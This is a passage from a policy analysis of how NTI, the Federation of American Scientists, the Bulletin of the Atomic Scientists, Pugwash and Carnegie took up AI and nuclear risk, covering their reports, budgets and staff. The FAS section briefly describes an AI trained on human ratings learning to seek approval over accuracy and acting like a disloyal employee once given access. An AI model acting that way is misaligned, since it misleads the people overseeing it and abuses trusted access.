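Shaw and colleagues ask how an adversary could turn ordinary commercial technology against a nuclear force, rather than the usual question of whether a computer might launch nuclear weapons. Much of their answer concerns the people who run the force. A smartphone may exchange as many as 200 fields of data with a cell tower, and data brokers sell some of the data that phones reveal. An AI system could search such data for the daily routines of people who work at a missile base. The adversary could then send each of them a message on a personal account, designed to frighten, deceive or blackmail that particular person. Perhaps no one else would see the messages, so commanders could be slow to notice an attack on hundreds of their staff at once.

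For the same reason, they doubt that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve any nuclear use, is enough. A president with full authority still decides on the basis of reports and warnings that someone may have corrupted. They list three kinds of new danger: nuclear forces become more vulnerable, a crisis can turn nuclear in more ways, and proliferation and nuclear terrorism become easier. They also see opportunities for more reliable warning of an attack, sturdier deterrence and better tools for arms control.

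Some of the report's examples are stronger than others. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks at five Russian air bases, one of them 2,700 miles from the Ukrainian border, and reportedly hit bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. This is direct evidence that cheap devices can reach a nuclear force deep inside a country. But the report also counts the exploding pagers that injured Hezbollah members in 2024 as a case of "mass microtargeting", its term for using AI to sort large numbers of people into targets. The pagers exploded because someone had put explosives in them before delivery, so the attack is much more relevant to supply chains than to AI.

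The interviews are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the project started from the views of NTI's own Science and Technology Advisory Group. Its members worried that replacing Cold War weapons with newer versions would not keep up with commercial technology. Some interviewees belonged to that group or to NTI's board, so the report's recommendation of innovation over replacement is not very surprising. The report states that it is not a consensus and that no single interviewee holds all its views. It is best read as a list of dangers to investigate, and it does not estimate how likely any of them is.

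They ask Congress for a National Security Commission on Nuclear Security Innovation and for new ways to involve technology companies in this work. Their next step was an expert study group to test the findings. NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security* describes the group as a mix of nuclear practitioners and technology innovators.

It is no longer clear who runs FutureSafe. A newsletter from around November 2025, when Christine Wormuth became chief executive, still called Kusnezov FutureSafe's vice president. By June 2026 NTI had moved his page, *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD*, to "Former Staff". The page gives neither a leaving date nor a successor. The impact report that Wormuth introduced in July 2026 has two pages on NTI's work with Hollywood, but mentions FutureSafe only as a line in the accounts and omits its November report.

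None of this proves that FutureSafe is winding down. NTI's website still advertises it, and its Innovation Forum has hosted Kimberly Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory. But a program built around one well-connected person is in a weak position once that person leaves. Moniz, Rohlfing, Kusnezov and Yassif, the four people most responsible for NTI's AI work in 2025, had all left their posts by mid-2026, though Moniz stayed on the board.

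### The 2025 accounts

NTI spent $23.19 million in 2025. The table follows the categories in its impact report.

| Category | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $4.85 million | 20.9% |
| Communications and public education | $4.13 million | 17.8% |
| Management | $4.09 million | 17.6% |
| Global Nuclear Policy Program | $3.62 million | 15.6% |
| Nuclear Materials Security | $3.21 million | 13.8% |
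| Fundraising | $1.61 million | 7.0% |
| FutureSafe | $0.85 million | 3.7% |
| Government Relations | $0.58 million | 2.5% |
| Other programs | $0.24 million | 1.0% |

FutureSafe is the only spending line with AI in its name. It received about an eighth of the two nuclear programs' combined $6.84 million, and about a fifth of what NTI spent on communications. The figure covers nearly a full year, since Kusnezov was at work by the end of January.

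The biosecurity program's AI work should count too, but the accounts don't separate it from the program's other projects. AI's share of NTI's spending was 3.7 percent if none of the biosecurity money went to AI, and 24.6 percent if all of it did. The actual share must be well inside that range, because the program also ran a forum for funders of biology research, a competition for young specialists and work on treaty compliance. If a third of the program's budget went to AI, the share would be about 11 percent, and if half did, about 14 percent. These fractions are guesses that only illustrate how much the share depends on a number NTI doesn't publish.

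The ends of the range are themselves somewhat uncertain. FutureSafe also covers satellites, drones and other technologies, so some of its $0.85 million paid for work that had little to do with AI. But Williams works in the nuclear policy program, and if NTI charged her time on the FutureSafe report to that program, the program's spending includes some AI work.

In 2025, NTI got 47 percent of its revenue from individuals, 31 percent from foundations, 19 percent from companies and 3 percent from governments other than the United States, so it depends less on any single foundation than many of its peers do. The donors to the November report were the Hess Foundation, Steven and Alison Krausz, and Ray and Meredith Rothrock. Ray Rothrock, a venture investor, was already on NTI's board, which has since elected him chair to succeed Nunn, according to NTI. Having a chair who has paid for AI work may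 protect that work better than a foundation grant would. Coefficient Giving also gave to NTI in 2025, but the donor list doesn't show whether the money was for AI.

### What carried over to China and Congress

NTI's longest-running contacts in China come from arms control and biosecurity. It holds a dialogue on biological risks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a nongovernmental body in Beijing. In 2025 NTI's biosecurity program took an American delegation to China for the dialogue's first in-person meeting since 2018. The agenda included AI-aided biological weapons, made-to-order DNA, and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

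Unlike many unofficial dialogues, this one produced a joint statement. The two sides called for mandatory screening of DNA orders, stricter oversight of research that could be misused, and safeguards against mirror life. Their old relationship had helped put AI on the agenda, but none of the points that NTI lists from the statement is specifically about AI. Perhaps the participants found it easier to agree on DNA orders, where a company can check a sequence before shipping it, than on software that anyone might download.

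The nuclear contacts come from NTI's campaign for fail-safe reviews, in which a government checks its nuclear forces for ways a weapon could go off by accident, by mistake or without authorization. The United States carried out a review between 2022 and 2024, after NTI had urged it to. In October 2025 NTI held a second workshop on the idea in Beijing with the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank. Moniz, Nunn and Rohlfing also met senior officials of the Chinese foreign ministry and the Communist Party. According to NTI, the officials were all positive about the reviews.

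A month later the Chinese government published an arms control document with language on preventing unauthorized or accidental launches, which NTI describes as a reflection of its progress. The timing suggests NTI may have had some influence, but a government has its own reasons to look careful with nuclear weapons, and officials may have drafted the passage before the visitors arrived.

Fail-safe reviews have since become a way for NTI's nuclear staff to work on AI. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by NTI in September 2026, Williams argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews: that a system behaves as its designers intended, that testing will reveal its faults, and that people make the important judgments. The first two may not hold for a model that learns from data, and the third may fail when a commander relies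 on the model's assessments under time pressure, even if the formal rules stay the same.

She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A fail-safe review would at least bring the two groups together. By NTI's count, 41 of 46 weapons and related systems in the American modernization plan will get new or upgraded digital components, so reviewers would probably have plenty to examine. Digital components need not contain AI, so the figure better reflects the opportunity to add AI than its current use.

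NTI has also begun a dialogue with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank, on nuclear risks between the United States and China, with particular attention to AI and outer space. It planned workshops for 2026 with former senior officials from both countries. This is the clearest case of nuclear contacts carrying over to AI, because the invited officials dealt with nuclear matters in government. In a YouGov poll that NTI and ReThink Media commissioned, 85 percent of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. The result is weak evidence of which concessions voters would accept, since few would reject cooperation against a danger in the abstract.

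NTI set up a Government Relations program in 2025, led by former senior congressional staff, and reports dozens of new contacts with members of Congress and their offices. Late that year, its biosecurity program and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, held an event on Capitol Hill called "Biosecurity and Innovation in the Age of AI". Young later became an honorary member of NTI's board. The relationship grew out of biotechnology rather than nuclear policy. NTI has also endorsed a bill to modernize biosecurity, but it does not say the bill resulted from the event.

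NTI's nuclear work in the same year had a more tangible result. To help prevent a return to explosive nuclear testing, it commissioned a poll in Nevada, the only state with the facilities for such tests, and recruited tourism businesses, chambers of commerce, conservation groups and people harmed by past tests. The state legislature then voted unanimously to urge the federal government to keep its testing moratorium. The campaign opposed a specific act in a known place, and its allies had a direct interest in preventing it. NTI reports no comparable vote on AI, and it has not yet found an equally simple demand or a group of voters with as much to lose.

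## The Federation of American Scientists

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945. They renamed it the Federation of American Scientists the next year, and it is now a think tank in Washington. Its leaders use this history to explain why they work on AI. Chief executive Daniel Correa said in the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) that "understanding and responding to how new technology will change the world" was the reason the founders created it. The federation's job posting *Associate Director, Global Risk* gives the same history, starting from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

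The Federation's founding story only partly fits AI. The founders had built the weapon they were warning about, which gave them an authority that almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project had. The people who run the Federation's AI project come from biodefense, nuclear policy and technology policy. The founders' closest counterparts today would be researchers at AI companies, whom the Federation has to invite as guests.

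### An eighteen-month project

Unlike NTI, which spread its AI work over two programs and several donors, the Federation put its work on AI and global risk into a single project funded solely by the Future of Life Institute. The Institute is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025) records a grant of $1.5 million for 18 months of work. In its September 11, 2024, announcement, the Federation promised expert workshops, "policy sprints", fellows, directed research and a global summit in Washington in 2026.

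The Federation decided to widen its scope before this money arrived. In October 2023 it set up a Global Risk program to cover nuclear policy, its long-running Nuclear Information Project and other emerging threats. The grant probably determined which emerging threat the program put first.

Most of the work took the form of roundtables. The organizers sent participants background papers, and afterwards the Federation published a summary of the discussion with policy options. The Federation's *AI & Global Risk Gala* lists the six summaries by month. The last column below classifies them by the kinds of AI work described earlier.

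| Summary report | Published | Kind of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| AI and NC3 | June 2025 | AI in nuclear forces |
| AI and military integration | December 2025 | Mostly outside the four kinds, since it covers ordinary forces too |
| AI and biological risks | January 2026 | AI-aided weapons |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and global risk | January 2026 | Risks from advanced AI itself |
| AI, cyber and global risk | January 2026 | AI-aided weapons |
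| AI and nuclear risks | March 2026 | AI in nuclear forces, AI as a tool |

Only two of the six are about nuclear weapons. The roundtable on AGI, meaning AI systems that might match or exceed people at most mental work, was furthest from what the Federation is known for.

The Federation of American Scientists' final report, *Converging Risks*, came out in May 2026. It thanks more than 300 workshop participants and names the 64 who agreed to public credit. Six of the 64 have the word "nuclear" in their job title or employer's name, and two of them work for Longview Philanthropy. This count slightly understates the number of nuclear specialists, since some have general titles, such as Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese nuclear policy. Still, the project drew far more on people from AI, cyber and biosecurity work than on the Federation's traditional circle.

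On May 20 the two organizations presented the report at a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced awards for the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the activist Sneha Revanur, Chris Meserole of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. The Federation also planned a forum on Capitol Hill, though as late as March it had been promising a summit. Almost everyone on the published guest list worked for an American institution.

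Some of the legislators the Federation invited do deal with nuclear weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, had introduced a bill to ban the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Representative Bacon, who had spoken at the February roundtable, was invited again. Of the two senators who received awards, the Federation praised Blackburn for defeating a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for a decade, and Blumenthal for bills on copyright, child safety and AI testing. These are mainstream technology issues, and an organization known only for its work on nuclear weapons would have had little reason to honor anyone for them.

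The Federation's summary of the project lists six roundtables, six briefings for policymakers and a press briefing. It does not mention any law, regulation or agency decision that followed, though hardly any time had passed.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The writers of *Converging Risks* had to fit nuclear, biological and cyber dangers into one account, and they borrowed a formula from American homeland security and intelligence agencies:

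Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

A threat is an actor with the intent and ability to do harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm through, and the consequence is the resulting damage. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a large cut in any one of them lowers the overall risk, even if the others stay high.

Their example is Cold War arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union remained hostile and heavily armed, so the threat hardly changed. Hotlines and early-warning protocols reduced vulnerability by making it less likely that one side would misread an accident as an attack. Treaties reduced the possible consequence by limiting the number of weapons either side could use. The two governments could do all this without trusting each other. The treaty the writers name, New START, dates from 2010, long after the Cold War, and had expired by the time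 they published.

AI makes the formula harder to use because it can change all three factors at once. It may help an attacker plan, add a component to the defender's system that nobody fully understands, and leave less time to respond. The factors can also stop being separate, because a weakness in training can produce a threat with no outside attacker involved. Developers train AI systems toward something they can measure, such as high ratings from human evaluators, and a capable system may learn to seek approval at the expense of accuracy. If its owners then give it passwords, tools and access to sensitive networks, it could behave like a disloyal employee.

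The writers concede that the formula is a rule of thumb. It helps policymakers ask which factor is easiest to change, but they can't use it to calculate how much AI raises the risk of nuclear war.

They think AI is unlikely to help terrorists without state backing build an advanced nuclear weapon in the near term. It could more plausibly help them plan an attack on a nuclear site or a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. The main obstacle would then shift from knowledge and organization to getting the material. If they are right, the work nuclear security groups have done for decades to secure radioactive sources becomes more valuable as AI improves.

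### The February 2026 roundtable

At the roundtable on February 10, 2026, one panel discussed what people working on AI could learn from the nuclear age, and the other discussed how AI might reduce nuclear risks. Ankit Panda wrote a background paper for the first panel, and Austin Long wrote one for the second. Senator Markey and Representative Bacon spoke to the audience of more than 60.

The participants found several similarities between nuclear technology and AI. Both attracted large investments. The Federation of American Scientists puts the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current spending on AI data centers at over $400 billion. Both led quickly to diplomacy, with a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and a Council of Europe treaty on AI in 2024. Governments have tried to control the ingredients of both, nuclear material and advanced chips. Both also have civilian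 and military uses.

These similarities are fairly general. The spending comparison, for example, sets one government's secret weapons program beside the commercial investments of many companies, so it shows little more than that both efforts were huge.

The differences they found matter more for policy. Governments developed nuclear weapons and tightly control them, whereas private companies lead AI research and pay for most of it. Several speakers objected to Washington's frequent calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI because the US government can't rely on secrecy and direct control over systems it doesn't build. Some suggested using existing corporate law and tort law, which lets people sue for harm.

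The dangers of AI are also less well understood than those of a nuclear explosion. Experts still dispute what AI might do, and the possible harms span civilian and military life. AI is easier to misuse because building a bomb requires scarce, guarded material, while many more people can reach an AI system and try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

These differences explain the doubt about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency would have no obvious thing to count, would have to deal with companies as well as states, and would need a bargain like the Nonproliferation Treaty's to persuade them to accept inspection. The participants wanted international cooperation and doubted only that this model would transfer. The Federation concludes cautiously that such proposals "may not be applicable".

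They saw more promise in small steps, such as shared definitions, voluntary company commitments, exchanges with allies, and agreed limits on the most dangerous uses. The Federation writes in its summary that no international mechanisms for governing AI exist, but a few pages later it cites the Council of Europe treaty as one sign of international concern. Perhaps it meant that no existing mechanism has inspectors or real power over companies.

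The participants listed eight uses of AI within nuclear forces, adding weapons research, communications and maintenance to the five functions in Long's paper. They worried most about speed. One panelist argued that delay can be useful in a crisis, since talks between people leave time for restraint. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, by contrast, treats rapid adoption as a race. The case of Stanislav Petrov supports the panelist. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, and a faster system might have left him less time to doubt it.

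The Federation drew five policy options from the day. The most practical one addresses what it calls function creep. An agency might approve a program to sort satellite images and later, without a clear decision, start using it to advise on targets. The Federation wants "firebreaks" that would require new testing and new permission before such a change. It also recommends testing the people and the software together, because a reliable program can still mislead a tired officer.

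It is hard to know how widely the participants shared any of these views, because the Federation attributes most of them to "participants" or "several speakers" and states that no individual necessarily endorses the options.

### The people who did the work

Jon Wolfsthal, the first director of the Global Risk program, had long worked in nuclear policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*, he had monitored the North Korean nuclear site at Yongbyon in the 1990s and helped negotiate New START. He had also been senior director for arms control and nonproliferation on President Obama's National Security Council and held senior posts at the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He led the program when the Federation won the grant and when it held the first roundtable, on NC3, in February 2025.

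Yong-Bee Lim arrived a month later as associate director. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) introduced him as an expert in biosecurity and emerging technologies. He had been deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab at the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, and the title of the final report echoes the lab's name. For his doctorate in biodefense, he studied amateur biologists who work outside universities and companies.

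By March 2026 Wolfsthal, the program's director, had left, and the Federation was calling Lim the project's leader. Lim kept the title of associate director, and the acknowledgments in the May report don't mention a new director. A biodefense specialist now led a project that had begun under an arms control negotiator, which made sense because four of its six subjects were non-nuclear.

The Federation's existing nuclear analysts helped with the project but did not run it. Matt Korda and Eliana Johns of the Nuclear Information Project contributed to the February roundtable and its report. The final report thanks the whole nuclear team but does not list them as core staff. It lists seven core staff besides Lim: Oliver Stephenson, associate director for AI policy; a project associate; the director of government affairs; and four communications staff. The number of communications staff suggests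 that much of the effort went into reaching policymakers and the press. Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, was senior adviser.

Stephenson belongs to a separate AI and emerging technology team, whose members also helped. The Federation had two fellows from the Horizon Institute, which places people with technical knowledge in Washington policy jobs. One, Abhay Katoch, worked on the February roundtable, and the other, Eric Gomez, is among the 64 named participants. The Federation mostly added AI and biosecurity people alongside its nuclear analysts, and there is little sign that it retrained the analysts.

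In a retrospective on the project, published on the Federation of American Scientists' own website, one staff member who had started out in nuclear nonproliferation wrote that they had always thought first of nuclear weapons when they heard the phrase "existential risks". After the project, they thought more about how AI connects and magnifies different dangers.

### A funder who was also a partner

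The Federation of American Scientists includes the usual statement that its reports express the authors' views and not necessarily those of the funder, the Future of Life Institute. The Institute also co-hosted the roundtables and the gala. The Federation's *AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) credits Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Institute's work on AI and national security, with one of the three background papers for the cyber discussion. Stephenson wrote the other two. Through Chaudhry's paper, the Institute helped decide what the participants read before they met.

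The Federation's public descriptions of the Institute also changed. In its 2024 announcement, the Federation disclosed the grant and mentioned the letter calling for a pause. In its gala announcement, it called the Institute a partner and "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank," but mentioned neither the letter nor the grant. The final report does disclose that the Institute, an advocacy group, paid for the work.

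The papers are more independent than these arrangements might suggest. *Converging Risks* presents three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but "normal" technology like electricity, and that it may lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. The third is closest to the Institute's own view, and the paper supports it with an Institute statement and an essay by the Institute's head, Anthony Aguirre. But it treats the other two seriously, at similar length, and doesn't choose among the three. It says that dealing with the risks "does not require halting innovation", which is well short of calling for a pause. Long's background paper for the February meeting also argued that AI would bring benefits at little risk in areas such as maintenance.

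The Institute's influence is more visible in the choice of questions. After describing the three views, the report examines global risks mainly through the second and third, on the grounds that the dangers show up most clearly there. That is reasonable in a report on global risk, but it means the skeptics' view gets a section of a chapter and little role in the analysis. The AGI roundtable is another example. A nuclear group might have studied AI in warning systems whoever funded it, but without the Institute's money it would have been less likely to hold a meeting on superhuman machines.

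Independence also matters more here than in the Federation's nuclear work. Anyone with the same satellite images can check its count of missile silos, but readers have no comparable way to check a judgment about how seriously to take the loss of control over AI, so they have to rely on the writers. The funding note does not specify whether the Institute saw drafts or could ask for changes.

### After the grant

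The project's eighteen months, counted from the announcement, would have ended in March 2026, when the last roundtable report came out. The gala closed the project two months later. The staff member's retrospective describes no next phase, and the final report's conclusion recommends many actions for policymakers but no further work for the Federation.

Some AI work had other support. The Federation and the British think tank BASIC are studying threats to mobile missile launchers with a Carnegie Corporation grant, and the study probably involves some AI. The AI policy team wasn't created only to serve the project. When the Federation hired Lim, it gave him a brief that went beyond the grant, including nuclear weapons, AI and national security, and space.

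In the opening pages of its largest AI report, the Federation lists its goals as fewer nuclear weapons, secure nuclear energy, less government secrecy, and no use of biological or chemical weapons. The next page describes the Global Risk program and gives nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and a collision with a large near-Earth object as key areas. Neither list includes AI, although the program had just spent a year and a half working on it.

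## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Pugwash

The Bulletin and Pugwash came out of the same circle of scientists, and some people worked for both. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's first editor, was a major organizer of the Pugwash conferences. Ruth Adams, who started as his research assistant, later edited the magazine, took part in Pugwash and ran the MacArthur Foundation's peace and security program. The Bulletin publishes experts' opinions for a wide audience, while Pugwash lets experts talk in private, so it is much harder to find out what they have said about AI at Pugwash than in the Bulletin.

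### Who sets the Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. It first appeared on the Bulletin's cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. Rabinowitch moved the hands himself, after talking to advisers, until he died in 1973. Rachel Bronson explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, while she was the Bulletin's president, that the job then passed to its Science and Security Board. According to an interview that Sam Heydt (2022) published, the board has met twice a year since then to discuss world events and reset the Clock.

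Kennette Benedict, who left MacArthur in 2005 to run the Bulletin, told Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that she restructured the board in 2008. She wanted one board to look after money and communications and another to advise on content and set the Clock. The second board now has about 18 members, who work in nuclear policy, climate, biology and technology. They consult a Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in January 2026. The members discuss the year's events and agree on a time without using a formula.

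### How other dangers joined nuclear war

For its first 60 years the Clock was mainly about nuclear weapons. Benedict broadened it in January 2007, when the Bulletin added climate change and other technologies to the reasons for moving it. The Bulletin announced the redesigned Clock in London and Washington, with Stephen Hawking among the speakers.

Some board members objected that this would dilute the Bulletin's mission, and the Chicago Tribune made the same complaint. Benedict answered that she was going back to the magazine's origins, because the founders had written about many technologies that could help or harm people. She also thought the magazine had strayed into human rights and regional conflicts. John Mecklin, who joined a few years later and became editor in chief in 2014, remembers board members still arguing about climate change when he arrived.

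In Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), Mecklin described how the list grew. He thinks the Bulletin also formally took up biotechnology, mainly biological warfare, in 2007. The editors later put biology into a broader group called "disruptive technologies", which he called a "grab bag" that also holds AI and some nanotechnology.

The editors have been thinking about AI for longer than the Bulletin's official descriptions suggest. Benedict recalls that it was one of the first subjects Mecklin raised when he arrived. Yet on the page with its January 2026 Clock statement, the Bulletin still described its third area as disruptive technologies "including developments in biotechnology". A few months later, in its *2025 Annual Report*, the same line ended with "biosecurity and artificial intelligence".

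### AI in the 2025 and 2026 statements

Each January the board explains the new time in a short statement. In 2025 it moved the Clock from 90 seconds to 89, and Countercurrents' *Closer than ever* (2025) reprints that year's statement. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains the next move, to 85 seconds, the closest the Clock had ever been to midnight.

The board doesn't publish how much weight it gave each danger, but the amount of text on each gives a rough idea of how much attention it got. The table sorts the words in each statement by subject. It covers only the text before the board turns from dangers to remedies, about 800 words in 2025 and 1,140 in 2026.

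| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 17% | 28% |
| Climate change | 15% | 18% |
| Biological threats, apart from AI | 11% | 17% |
| AI, including its effects on biology and disinformation | 14% | 14% |
| Everything else | 43% | 23% |

AI took up about a seventh of the argument in both the 2025 and 2026 statements. The board spread four sentences on AI over three paragraphs in 2025 and gave AI its own paragraph in 2026, but the whole statement also grew. Coverage of nuclear weapons grew the most, partly because the board moved its discussion of conflict in space into the nuclear paragraphs. These counts measure attention, and a single sentence about nuclear decisions may have mattered more to the board than a whole paragraph on disinformation.

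The board's concerns about AI changed little from 2025 to 2026. In 2025 it wrote that AI might help terrorists or countries design biological weapons, that militaries were already using AI to pick targets, and that AI made false information easier to spread. In 2026 it repeated all three concerns in some form, added that language models tend to make things up, and criticized President Trump for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety.

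AI was more prominent in the board's recommendations. In 2025 the board asked only that the United States, China and Russia start talking about global threats in general. In 2026 it made four proposals, two of them involving AI. It called for cooperation to keep AI from helping anyone create biological threats, and for the same three countries to discuss guidelines for military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems".

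The board's longer background text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), gives the reasoning behind that last proposal. Like Austin Long, the board considers AI fairly harmless in logistics and planning, and sees the real problem in its use for decisions to use weapons. The head of US Strategic Command had recently said that a person would always make the final decision on nuclear use, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that person. The board thought that relying too heavily on software nobody can inspect would be dangerous even if a person made the final decision. A year earlier, board member Herbert Lin had asked "how and when, if at all" AI should support such decisions, as quoted in Dombovari's *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025).

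Neither statement mentions the possibility that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems, and the 2026 background text doesn't discuss it either. The Clock's treatment of AI therefore mostly covers AI in nuclear forces and AI-aided weapons. It also covers disinformation, which fits none of the four kinds of AI work.

### Editors, funders and board members

Sara Goudarzi edits the Bulletin's coverage of disruptive technologies, including AI, and Abi Olvera, an editorial fellow, writes about AI, according to the Bulletin's *A year in review* (2026). Mecklin retired in 2026, and *What's new at the Bulletin* lists Sharon Weinberger as the new editor in chief. Outside specialists write many of the articles. One of these, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, June 2026), followed a California meeting of more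 than 100 experts on how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute, which funded the Federation of American Scientists' AI project, also supports the Bulletin's coverage. The Future of Life Institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) records a grant of $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information and military systems. The series began that October, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI Power Trip* (2025) discloses the funding. An early article covered how the new American fee for skilled-worker visas affects AI research, a subject far from catastrophic risk.

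The grant was large for the Bulletin, equal to nearly half of its foundation grant revenue in the fiscal year that ended a week before the Institute published the grant. Foundation grants that year came to about $665,000, or 19 percent of the Bulletin's $3.5 million revenue.

The Institute is also linked to the magazine through Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded the Institute and sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which the Clock setters consult. In November 2025 he spoke alongside a Google vice president at the Bulletin's annual fundraising event, whose subject was AI as an existential risk. There is little sign that these ties have influenced the Clock. Loss of control over AI is one of the Institute's central concerns, but the Clock setters left it out of the statement they issued two months later.

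The people who speak on AI for the Science and Security Board come mostly from security policy. Lin, a Stanford researcher, works on cyber conflict and AI and once handled arms control for the House Armed Services Committee. He served on the board from 2016 to 2025 and had left before it set the Clock in January 2026. Steve Fetter, a scholar of nuclear arms control, commented on AI policy in the 2026 press release.

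Lin returned to the Science and Security Board in June 2026, and Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in Asian nuclear forces and open-source intelligence, joined at the same time. Lewis also serves on the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026). He can see how a company tests for the dangers the board writes about, but his role also means that someone working with an AI company will help decide how much AI adds to the world's danger. His first Clock setting should be the one in January 2027.

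Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, worked on arms control at the State Department, and The Irish Times' *Doomsday Clock moves closer than ever to midnight* (2026) calls her a nuclear policy expert. When she welcomed Lin back, she said the challenges of nuclear weapons and of technologies such as AI "continue to intertwine" and praised his thinking on how AI affects nuclear escalation. Mecklin was blunter, telling Salon that the United States and China were "very stupidly" in an AI arms race that smart leaders could negotiate their way out of.

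Some of the Bulletin's best AI journalism is also related to its original subject, nuclear weapons. In 2025 it gave its prize for young writers to Ethan Beaty for an article on how AI-generated falsehoods hamper emergency services. One of his examples was a fake audio clip from the fighting between India and Pakistan that May, in which a Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. Readers still come mainly for nuclear news, at least in a crisis. The Bulletin reports that its most-read article of the year, on American plans to bomb an Iranian enrichment plant, drew more than 430,000 views.

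### One Clock for several dangers

Critics have called the Clock a gimmick because nobody can measure what it is supposed to show. It also combines nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI in a single setting, which can hide changes in each. If the board thought that nuclear danger had eased and the danger from AI had grown by about the same amount, it would have no reason to move the hands, and a newspaper reader would conclude that nothing had happened. When the hands do move, readers can't tell from the setting which danger was responsible. Old and new settings are also hard to compare, since the seven minutes set in 1947 reflected a judgment about the bomb, while the 85 seconds set in 2026 covers at least four dangers.

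The Bulletin's first answer is that the Clock was never a measurement. Mecklin calls it a metaphor based on the judgment of some of the best experts in these fields. He says it explains existential risk to somewhere between the high tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of people, and asks what else reaches so many. Benedict also says that people may make fun of the Clock but pay attention to it.

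This is a good defense of having a Clock, but a weaker defense of having only one number, which is easy to report but hides what the experts think about each danger. The background texts on each subject help readers who look for them, but they describe the dangers without ranking them. It was only in an interview that Mecklin said the board chose 85 seconds "in significant part" because it considers nuclear risk very extreme. The board could include this kind of explanation for each danger in its own text without changing the Clock.

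Bell's view that the dangers are intertwined is probably the better reason for a combined Clock. AI in an early-warning system, for instance, is both a nuclear risk and a technology risk, so two separate clocks would either count it twice or leave it out of one. The argument applies best to AI in nuclear forces, and less well to visa rules or faked health videos, which the Bulletin covers under the same heading.

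### Pugwash

Pugwash's international organization holds large conferences and smaller workshops on particular subjects, and national groups in many countries, such as U.S. Pugwash, run their own projects. Pugwash has no equivalent of the Doomsday Clock, and a private workshop on AI in nuclear command could change a few officials' minds without producing any document that names them.

In January 2026 Carnegie Corporation of New York listed a $500,000 grant to U.S. Pugwash, somewhat above that round's average of about $410,000. Carnegie didn't mention AI in the grant's stated purpose. It named AI in the purposes of two other grants on the same list, so it probably would have done so here if AI had been the main subject. This is modest evidence that the American group's newest large project is traditional nuclear work, though participants may still discuss AI, which is hard to avoid in any current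 conversation about warning systems or missile defense. The grant isn't evidence of what is on the agendas of the international conferences or the other national groups.

In 2026 the Bulletin's board called for talks among Americans, Russians and Chinese on AI in nuclear command, which are close to what Pugwash was founded to host. But a treaty came eight years after the missile defense exchanges of 1964, and AI may not allow that much time, since language models reached the general public only in late 2022 and militaries are already adopting them. The right participants would also be harder to bring together. In the 1960s the scientists at the meetings could judge whether an interceptor would work. A comparable meeting on AI would need people from the companies that build the models, and a promise of privacy may not be enough to let them speak freely if their employers treat the relevant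 facts as trade secrets.

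## The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace

The Carnegie Endowment, founded in 1910, is a global think tank with research centers in Washington, Brussels, New Delhi and elsewhere. Nuclear policy is only one of its programs. Its AI work developed mainly in a separate Technology and International Affairs program, which two nuclear specialists helped to start.

### From cyberattacks to AI

The technology program began as a project on cyberattacks. In October 2015 the Endowment hired Tim Maurer from the think tank New America to help develop shared rules for cyberattacks between states. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative* (2015), he would work with George Perkovich and Ariel Levite. Perkovich had written a prize-winning book on India's bomb, and Levite had been a senior official at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission.

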